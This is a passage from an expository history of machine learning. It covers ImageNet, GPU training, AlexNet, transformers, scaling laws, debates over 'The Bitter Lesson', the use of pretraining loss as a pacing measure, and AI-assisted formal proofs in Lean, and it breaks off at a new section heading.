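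Each worker saw a definition and a set of pictures and marked the ones that fitted. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about narrow categories, so several people voted on each picture. The number of votes needed varied by category. When two people said yes and nobody said no, the label was 97 per cent likely to be correct for "cat" but only 83 per cent likely for "Burmese cat". The system estimated these probabilities from a sample of pictures in each category that at least ten people had checked. It then collected votes on every other picture until the label was likely enough to be correct. Other people checked 80 of the categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the pictures were correctly labelled.

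From 2010 the project ran a yearly competition in the style of DARPA's shared tests. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the 2012 competition had 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 categories, 120 of them breeds of dog. The organisers kept the labels of another 100,000 test pictures secret. A program could make five guesses for each picture, because a photograph labelled "dog" might also show a ball and a sofa. It scored an error if none was right. The older competition that inspired ImageNet's had only 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures.

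People had therefore put a great deal of knowledge into ImageNet, as labels rather than rules. WordNet's hierarchy, the part most like symbolic AI, turned out to matter least. Li and Deng noted in 2017 that relatively few projects had used it.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Larger datasets were little use to anyone whose program would need months to learn from them. Neural networks were slow to train, but nearly all the work consists of one operation. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If the matrix $W$ holds the weights, with a row for each unit, and $X$ holds a batch of examples, with a column for each, then the outputs of the whole layer are

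$$H = \sigma(WX)$$

where $\sigma$ is the curve that turns each sum into an output. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs and a batch of 192 examples needs 192 million multiplications. No sum depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could work on all 192,000 of them at once. Backpropagation, which passes the error back through the layers, uses the same kind of multiplication with the matrix turned on its side.

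Designers give much of an ordinary processor's area to memory and control circuits, which help it get quickly through a long chain of different instructions, such as a program full of if-then rules. Graphics processors were developed for video games, which need nearly the same calculation for every point on the screen many times a second, so most of their area is used for arithmetic. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a card for gamers, had 240 small cores, while a typical desktop processor had two or four. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards for general calculation without having to write the work as graphics operations.

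In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices on their graphics card took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5 per cent of that time spent on arithmetic. The rest went on moving numbers between the computer's memory and the card's. To benefit from the card's speed, they had to reduce these transfers, so they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

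With that arrangement, the card was 12 to 72 times faster than a desktop processor with two cores, and the largest networks gained the most. A network with 45 million weights could learn from a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day. A network that used many small matrices ran only about ten times faster. In 2010 Intel engineers carefully tuned a range of other programs for both kinds of chip and found the same graphics card only about 2.5 times faster on average. Intel had an interest in the result because it sells ordinary processors, but the comparison was fair for many kinds of calculation. Calculations with large matrices are among those that graphics processors do best.

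### Speech recognition changes first

Banks had used neural networks to read cheques since 1996, but in the later revival the networks succeeded at recognising speech before photographs. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped make backpropagation famous, started a summer project at Microsoft with two students. According to Communications of the ACM, they took a few months to match a speech system the company had worked on for over a decade. Another student took the method to Google, which soon put it into Android phones.

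Neural networks replaced only the part of the recogniser that estimated how well each slice of sound fitted each hidden state. The hidden Markov model and the language model stayed as Frederick Jelinek's generation had designed them. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that this change cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, using the same 309 hours of training speech. The gain therefore came from the model and from the computing power that made it practical to train. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to do as well.

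### AlexNet

Most entries to the early ImageNet competitions worked in two stages. First, they turned each picture into a long list of numbers, using formulas that people had designed over many years, such as one that records the directions of the edges in a small patch. A support vector machine or a similar method then learned to sort the lists into categories. The best error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011.

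In 2012 Hinton entered the competition with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their program, now called AlexNet after Krizhevsky, was a convolutional network like the one Yann LeCun's group had used to recognise digits in 1989, but with about 6,000 times as many weights. It learned directly from the colours of the pixels.

| Layers | What they do | Weights | Multiplications per picture |
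|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 (convolutional) | Slide small detectors across the picture, then across the previous layer's output | 2.3 million | 666 million |
| 6–8 (fully connected) | Combine everything found so far into a score for each of the 1,000 categories | 58.6 million | 59 million |

The convolutional layers hold about 4 per cent of the weights but account for 92 per cent of the arithmetic, because the network applies each detector at every position in the picture.

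The network did not fit into the memory of a single graphics card, so Krizhevsky split it across two GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. Each card held half of the units, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and used each picture about 90 times.

AlexNet also used several techniques that the networks of the 1990s had mostly done without. The smooth curve in those networks has a slope of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope at every layer. Leaving the weights aside, seven such layers shrink the signal at least 16,000-fold, so the early layers hardly learn. AlexNet's units, called rectified linear units, output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one:

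$$f(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The slope is 1 whenever the unit is on, so the signal passes through undiminished. On a smaller set of pictures, a network with these units reached a given error rate six times faster than one that used another common smooth curve, which can also have a slope of 1 but flattens out for large sums.

The other main difficulty was that a network with 61 million weights can easily memorise 1.2 million pictures. Krizhevsky trained on random crops and mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions of every picture. He also used dropout, without which the network memorised far too much. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in two of the last three layers each time the network processes an example, so a unit can't rely on particular others and has to learn something useful by itself.

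AlexNet's error rate is usually given as 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues report that this entry also used ImageNet pictures from outside the competition. With only the official training set, which is the fairer comparison, AlexNet reached 16.4 per cent by averaging the predictions of five networks. A single network got about 18 per cent, which was still far ahead of every other team. The runner-up had done slightly worse than the previous year's winner. In 2013 nearly all of the 24 teams used convolutional networks, and the best error rate fell to 11.7 per cent.

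### Could it have happened earlier?

Backpropagation was widely known from 1986, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Each picture needs about 724 million multiplications and as many additions in the forward pass. The backward pass roughly triples that, and training went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, which gives the same total.

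The table divides this total by the speeds of some earlier machines. These are the makers' theoretical maximum speeds, except for the VAX's, which comes from a standard test.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet once |
|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780, a common university computer in 1985 | 140,000 | 106,000 years |
| Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985 | 1.9 billion | 7.8 years |
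| Desktop PC with a 100 MHz Pentium, 1995 | 100 million | 149 years |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel in Japan, the fastest computer of 1995 | 236 billion | 23 days |
| Two GTX 580 graphics cards, 2012 | 3.2 trillion | 5 to 6 days (actual) |

The real times would have been longer, because programs seldom reach a machine's maximum speed. Krizhevsky's cards ran at about 30 per cent of theirs. At the same percentage, the Cray-2 would have taken 26 years and the Japanese machine 11 weeks.

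The experiment was impossible in 1985. In 1995, someone with sole use of the world's fastest computer for a few months could have completed just one run. Designing a network takes many runs, since nobody knows in advance how many layers to use or how fast to change the weights. The data would have been just as hard to get. The training pictures take up about 250 gigabytes, and a new PC in 1995 had a disk of about one gigabyte. There was also no web full of photographs to search and no website with 49,000 people willing to label them.

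### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this kind of accident "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that title. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software available at the time, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples is Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s that nobody could build because the parts were too hard to make. Her main example is neural networks, whose basic methods existed for decades before there was a suitable chip, the graphics processor, which had been designed for games.

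Hooker's most striking evidence is a pair of experiments a year apart. For *Building high level features* (2012), researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network with about a billion connections on still frames from random YouTube videos. One of its units came to respond to cats, although no frame had been labeled as containing one. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 ordinary processor cores. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) reports training a network of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics cards.

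The opposing view is that the techniques mattered as much as the chips. Rectified units and dropout were new to most researchers in 2012, and Seide's speech results show how much a better model can improve performance on the same data. Researchers using other methods also had graphics cards. A team from Amsterdam used one to train a support vector machine for the 2011 ImageNet competition and got an error rate of 31 per cent. Hooker could reply that this result supports her view that what counts is how well a method fits the chip, because support vector machines of that kind still had to compare each picture with many others.

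Faster hardware appears to have mattered more than new techniques. Rectified units made training about six times faster, while a single GTX 580 was, on paper, nearly 16,000 times faster than a 1995 desktop. The best test is a 2010 experiment by Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Lugano, who trained plain networks on a graphics card with 1980s backpropagation and none of the new techniques. They used large numbers of slightly distorted digits as extra examples and reached an error rate of 0.35 per cent, the lowest reported until then on the standard set of handwritten digits.

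That test used tiny pictures of ten digits. Dropout and the altered pictures kept AlexNet from memorising its training set, which a faster chip would not have done. They were therefore probably necessary for ImageNet, while rectified units mainly saved time and probably were not. But dropout takes only a few lines of code, and rectified units date from the 1960s. It seems likely that researchers discovered how useful these techniques were around 2010 partly because they could by then test an idea on a large network in a week.

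Hooker's claim about losing ideas is much harder to test. She mentions capsule networks, a later proposal of Hinton's in which groups of units represent an object's position as well as its presence. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, found in 2019 that the operations these networks need ran badly on existing chips and software, so few people could train large ones. Capsule networks might have done better on a chip designed for them, but nobody has had much reason to build one.

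## Scaling up language models, 2017–2026

After AlexNet, most researchers trained their neural networks on graphics processors, but the recurrent networks they used for language ran inefficiently on these chips. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. It can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. Processing many sentences at once helps, but long sentences soon fill the chip's memory.

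In 2017 eight researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer. In this network, each word takes information directly from the others through an operation called attention, instead of relying on a running summary of the text.

### Attention in two words

For each word the network calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To find how much one word should draw on another, it multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives a score $s$. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

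$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

and then uses the weights to average the values.

"Time flies" and "fruit flies", which the taggers described earlier failed on, make a small example with invented numbers. The value here is a single number, 1 for evidence that "flies" is a noun and −1 for evidence that it is a verb. The query for "flies" is (2, 1).

| Word | Key | Score | Value |
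|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| time | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| flies | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

After "fruit", the weights are 0.73 for "fruit" and 0.27 for "flies", and the average is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so "flies" is a noun. After "time", the weights are 0.27 for "time" and 0.73 for "flies", and the average is −0.73, so "flies" is a verb.

Counting word pairs could also have told these phrases apart, but it would have needed about 1.6 billion counts for the vocabulary of the Brown Corpus. A list of 100 numbers for each word takes only about 4 million parameters, and every word uses the same formulas to turn its list into a query, a key and a value. Real transformers use longer lists, many attention operations in each layer and extra numbers that record word order. Training determines all of these numbers, and most have no meaning a person could name.

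Attention suits graphics processors because the queries for a whole passage form one matrix and the keys form another, so a single matrix multiplication gives every score. A recurrent network needs 1,000 successive steps to read 1,000 words, while a transformer with 12 layers needs only 12 steps, though each involves up to a million scores. In Google's English-to-German translation tests, the smaller of two transformers scored 27.3 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations. The company's previous system scored 24.6 and took about seven times as much arithmetic to train.

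### Predictable returns

A transformer can learn from any text by predicting the next word, because the text already contains the answer, as it did in Banko and Brill's tests with "then" and "than". The usual score, called the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. Raschka (2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the probabilities for two words were 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss would be 1.50. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 4.5, a measure that Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had used in the 1970s. Modern models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

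In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They had trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the training compute $C$, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These returns were poor but predictable. A laboratory could train a series of small models, extend the line and forecast the loss of a run that would cost millions of dollars. Nobody could forecast in the same way what a model with that loss would be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a few months later, could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its input, without specific training for those tasks. Its training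 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 670,000 times as many as AlexNet's.

Kaplan's group also worked out how to divide computation between a larger model and more text. They concluded that most of any increase should go to model size, so that ten times the computation would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

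Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the scaling rule from Kaplan's group in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They thought Kaplan's group had gone wrong mainly by using the same schedule for reducing the size of weight changes in every run, regardless of its length. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of a broad set of exam questions correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

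### A worked budget

For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way forward, and backpropagation roughly triples the total. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Hoffmann's results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting $D = 20N$ into the formula $C = 6ND$ gives $C = 120N^2$, so the best model size for a compute budget $C$ is $N = \sqrt{C/120}$. For GPT-3's budget, that is the square root of $2.6 \times 10^{21}$, or about 51 billion parameters.

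| | Parameters | Tokens of text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| The same budget under Hoffmann's rule | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |
| A budget 100 times larger under Hoffmann's rule | 510 billion | 10 trillion | 20 |
| GPT-3's budget at 2,000 tokens per parameter | 5.1 billion | 10 trillion | 2,000 |

The departure from Hoffmann's rule in the last row is deliberate. The rule finds the lowest loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards, which grows with its size. A company with many users would therefore prefer a smaller model trained on more data. According to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, developers now train leading models up to 100 times past Hoffmann's optimum for this reason. If that figure refers to tokens per parameter,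 the ratio is up to about 2,000.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, argued in a short essay of March 2019, "The Bitter Lesson", that AI researchers should rely on general methods that can use growing computing power. In his account, researchers work as if computing power were fixed, because it changes little within one project, so they try to improve a program by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge often makes the program worse at using faster machines. Over a longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that general methods, of which he named search and learning, work better. He found the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted the methods based on their own understanding to succeed.

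Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess fits well, since Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions. The speech example is oversimplified. Sutton wrote that statistical methods beat methods based on human knowledge in ARPA's contest in the 1970s, but Harpy, the program that met ARPA's targets, used a grammar and pronunciations written by hand. Harpy did borrow the idea of one large network, searched as a whole, from the statistical Dragon system.

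The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people had designed the convolutional networks that Sutton cited as a success for learning, and had built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in an image. People also choose a network's structure for each problem, and they collect and label the data. Brooks thought that relying on learning only moved the human ingenuity elsewhere. He also objected that the learning systems needed far more examples than a child does and far more power than a brain, and that chips were no longer improving at their old rate. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human work, data and power.

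Later results mostly favoured Sutton on the first point. In 2020 a Google team applied a transformer to images with almost none of the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network. It did worse than good convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. The built-in assumptions could therefore make up for a great deal of missing data, but enough data could replace them. Brooks's point about cost has held up better, because only a handful of companies could afford the largest training runs.

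Sutton disagreed with the many people who took the success of language models as proof of the bitter lesson. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such models use huge amounts of computing but also build in lots of human knowledge in the form of text. In his view they learn to imitate what people write, and nothing in the world corrects them when they are wrong. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of his lesson. His objection has some force, since the supply of human writing can't grow as fast as the supply of chips.

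### When the text runs short

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Under Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through that text would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters and take about $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ operations. Companies seldom publish their training compute, but Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, among the largest runs of 2025, at roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$, which would leave room for a fiftyfold increase. However, a model trained at 2,000 tokens per parameter would use up the same text with only 150 billion parameters and $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is less than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Companies that want small, cheap models will therefore probably run out of text much sooner.

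One response is to choose better text. To measure how much this had helped, Patel and Han took a model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on every combination. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. By 2025, builders of text collections were using copies of much of the web and had trained other programs to predict which pages would be useful. Patel and Han scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years.

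Patel and Han's largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, so their results probably exaggerate the importance of the training text. A small model has less capacity, so bad pages harm it more. Patel and Han also point out that many new designs helped mainly by stopping very large runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

Another response is synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. In 2001 Banko and Brill found that a program that labelled its own training examples improved for a while and then got worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that if each generation of a model trains on the output of the last, unusual cases disappear first and the text eventually becomes nonsense. Other researchers found that this does not happen if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. Laboratories use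 synthetic data widely, but Patel and Han did not test whether it can expand a collection without harming the model. If it can't, they think there will be a stall in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

### Learning from checked answers

Developers could also train a model on the results of its own attempts. Reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, adjusts a model according to rewards, much as Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights during play. It works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests.

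Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. Each correct solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes every token in the two correct solutions more probable, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to 0.25. Over many problems, the model learns to write longer chains of reasoning and check its own steps, because solutions that do so are more often right, and no person has to write example solutions for it.

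OpenAI released its first model of this type, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method in detail. Reinforcement learning alone raised one of its models' scores on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model had already learned to predict text written by people, so it was not learning from scratch, as Sutton wanted. But its improvement is hard to call imitation, since nobody had shown it how to solve the problems. The same kind of training later contributed to the mathematics results described in the next section.

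Overall performance seems to have started improving faster at about this time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Reinforcement learning is the likely cause, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers also began to use more computing power for each answer in the same few months, and the two effects are hard to separate. One test showed no acceleration, but it allowed only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

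### OpenAI's loss curve

By 2025 many people believed that pretraining had reached its limit. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats most other AI techniques as ways of using what a model learns by predicting a very large corpus. He wanted companies to use the loss in setting common limits on how fast they advance.

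Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time must have come mostly from later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

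More computing alone would not normally make the loss fall this fast. Under Kaplan's formula, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls a little more slowly each year. To make it fall seven times as fast with unchanged methods, a company would have to raise its yearly growth factor to the seventh power. Epoch AI had estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even starting from fourfold growth, a company would have needed 16,384 times as much compute after one year, which was impossible. The formula assumes fixed methods, so the faster fall suggests that the methods improved.

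Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. If last year's methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match a new model that actually took $3 \times 10^{25}$, better methods account for a factor of about three, and the increase in compute accounts for the rest. He adds that some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones, so the factor partly depends on the compute. OpenAI could do this calculation, but outsiders can't, because it published a graph of the loss by date and not the graph by compute that Raschka asked for.

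Without that graph, the calculation with 16,384 depends on how fast OpenAI's compute was growing before 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that it was hardly growing. In this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power all at once. If pretraining compute had been growing by only 30 per cent a year, a sevenfold steeper fall would need 6.3-fold growth a year, which is easy to believe. gw's explanation still includes two years of better methods, and it differs from the more dramatic reading mainly in predicting that the fast fall will not last.

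The measurement is also open to doubt. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. A company that added more code to its training text would also lower its loss on code without necessarily improving at anything else. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how poorly loss can reflect ability. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. This is the old problem of zero counts, in which a single word given zero probability makes the perplexity infinite.

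Kaplan (2026), now chief scientist at Anthropic, responded on 4 December with the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than at OpenAI, according to METR, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. This fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI. METR also estimates the change at OpenAI at between four- and tenfold, depending on how one fits the lines.

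### Loss and ability

Kaplan's main reservation is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the clearest example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this effect for models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, scores rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. These models are some months behind the leaders, so the proportion may differ at OpenAI or Anthropic.

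Conversely, a sudden fall in loss need not show up in the scores. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's has a bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that progress in this ability can raise scores while the loss barely moves, or slow down while the loss falls.

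Prices give some separate evidence of better methods. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI study which found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen about 47 per cent a quarter for three years, or 13-fold a year. The cost of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast. Chip performance for the same money has improved by perhaps a third a year, so hardware explains little of the drop. Most of it must come from smaller models that do the work of larger ones, more efficient ways of running them, and competition between sellers, which lowers prices without any technical progress. The figure applies to levels of performance that some model has already reached, and being the first to reach a new level has become more expensive almost every year.

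## Learned models joined to proof checkers, 2018–2026

A program can easily check a numerical answer, but research mathematicians mostly want proofs, and an expert can take months to check a long proof in ordinary language. A computer can check each step of a proof written in formal logic. From 2018 onwards, researchers increasingly used formal logic to check steps that a learned model proposes.

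### A proof in Lean

A proof assistant is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. AI researchers mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013. Here is a Lean proof of theorem 2.45 from *Principia Mathematica*, which took the Logic Theorist 12 minutes:

```lean
theorem t (p q : Prop) : ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p := by
  intro h
  intro hp
  apply h
  exact Or.inl hp
```

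1. The first line states the theorem: for any statements p and q, if "p or q" is false, then p is false. The proof comes after `by`.
2. `intro h` assumes that "p or q" is false and names this assumption h. The goal is now "not p".
3. In Lean, "not p" means that p leads to a contradiction. `intro hp` therefore assumes p, under the name hp, and the goal becomes a contradiction.
4. By assumption h, "p or q" leads to a contradiction. `apply h` uses this, so it is now enough to prove "p or q".
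5. `Or.inl` turns a proof of the left-hand statement into a proof of "left or right". Since hp is a proof of p, no goals remain.

If the last line used `Or.inr`, which needs a proof of q, Lean would reject it. Lean also lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing step and add their own axioms, so a reader has to check the proof for both. *Noperthedron*, a Lean proof that a copy of a certain solid cannot pass through a hole cut in the original, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and takes about five minutes to check on a 16-core computer.

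Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing formal proofs used to take far longer than checking them. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week.

### Learning which step to try next

Thousands of known theorems may apply at any point in a proof, and most lead nowhere. A learned model can suggest which to try. On the proof above, the loop would go like this:

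1. After the third line, the model receives the assumptions h and hp and the goal, a contradiction.
2. It gives probabilities to possible next lines and picks a few, such as `exact hp` and `apply h`.
3. Lean rejects `exact hp`, because hp proves p and not a contradiction. It accepts `apply h` and returns the new goal, "p or q".
4. The search continues from the accepted lines, mostly from those that the model rates as closest to a finished proof.
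5. When no goals remain, the program has a correct proof. Training then makes its steps more probable in similar positions.

In 2018 Cezary Kaliszyk, Josef Urban and colleagues trained a prover on its own earlier attempts, using a small statistical model. Given the same number of steps, it solved over 40 per cent more problems than an untrained prover. Two years later, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI used a transformer to prove about 56 per cent of the theorems they had held back from a formal library for testing.

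Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, ran the loop on a much larger scale. DeepMind first trained a transformer to predict code and mathematical text, then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. To provide many more practice problems, another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. When stuck on a hard problem, it generated variants, trained on those and then returned to the original.

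For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

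In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal standard. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved the same five problems with proofs written in Lean. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks on that year's problems.

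The Logic Theorist and AlphaProof both search for a chain of steps, each allowed by logic, that leads to a theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb for choosing steps, and only a person could improve them. AlphaProof chooses steps using learned weights, which improve as Lean accepts more proofs. Learning also addresses the main weakness of resolution provers, which had no good way to tell which steps led towards the goal.

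### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI solved a version of the problem that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, nearly half as many as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

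For a fluid with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$, the main equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u - \nu \Delta u + \nabla p = f$$

where $f$ is the outside force. Anybody can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, work out the left-hand side and call the result $f$. The equation then holds automatically. But $f$ normally becomes infinite too, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow in which the separate terms on the left grow without limit but cancel so precisely that their sum stays smooth.

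The flow is a vortex that shrinks towards a point. Apart from a small correction, each time the remaining time falls 100-fold, the speed rises 10-fold and the volume of the vortex falls 1,000-fold. Its energy is proportional to the volume times the speed squared, so it falls 10-fold. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra used Lean only after the search, taking another 17 hours to formalise the result and have Lean check it. At Barendregt and Wiedijk's rate of a week per page, one person would have needed more than three years to formalise the paper's roughly 165 pages. The accompanying code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever. It also proves a version for space that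 repeats periodically. These are C and D of the prize problem's four official statements.

The other two concern fluids with no outside force. On 20 November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, produced with heavy use of AI, that such a fluid can also reach infinite speed. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the routes experts had expected. They used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The same idea shows that 2 has an exact square root near 1.414, because 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more.

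Lean checked this result too, and a similar one about fluids without viscosity that Buckmaster and Alpöge proved with Matei Coiculescu. Tao thought the paper on fluids with viscosity still needed work to become a properly written proof. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. That proof existed only as an enormous body of Lean code, so mathematicians had to work out its strategy from that.

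### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

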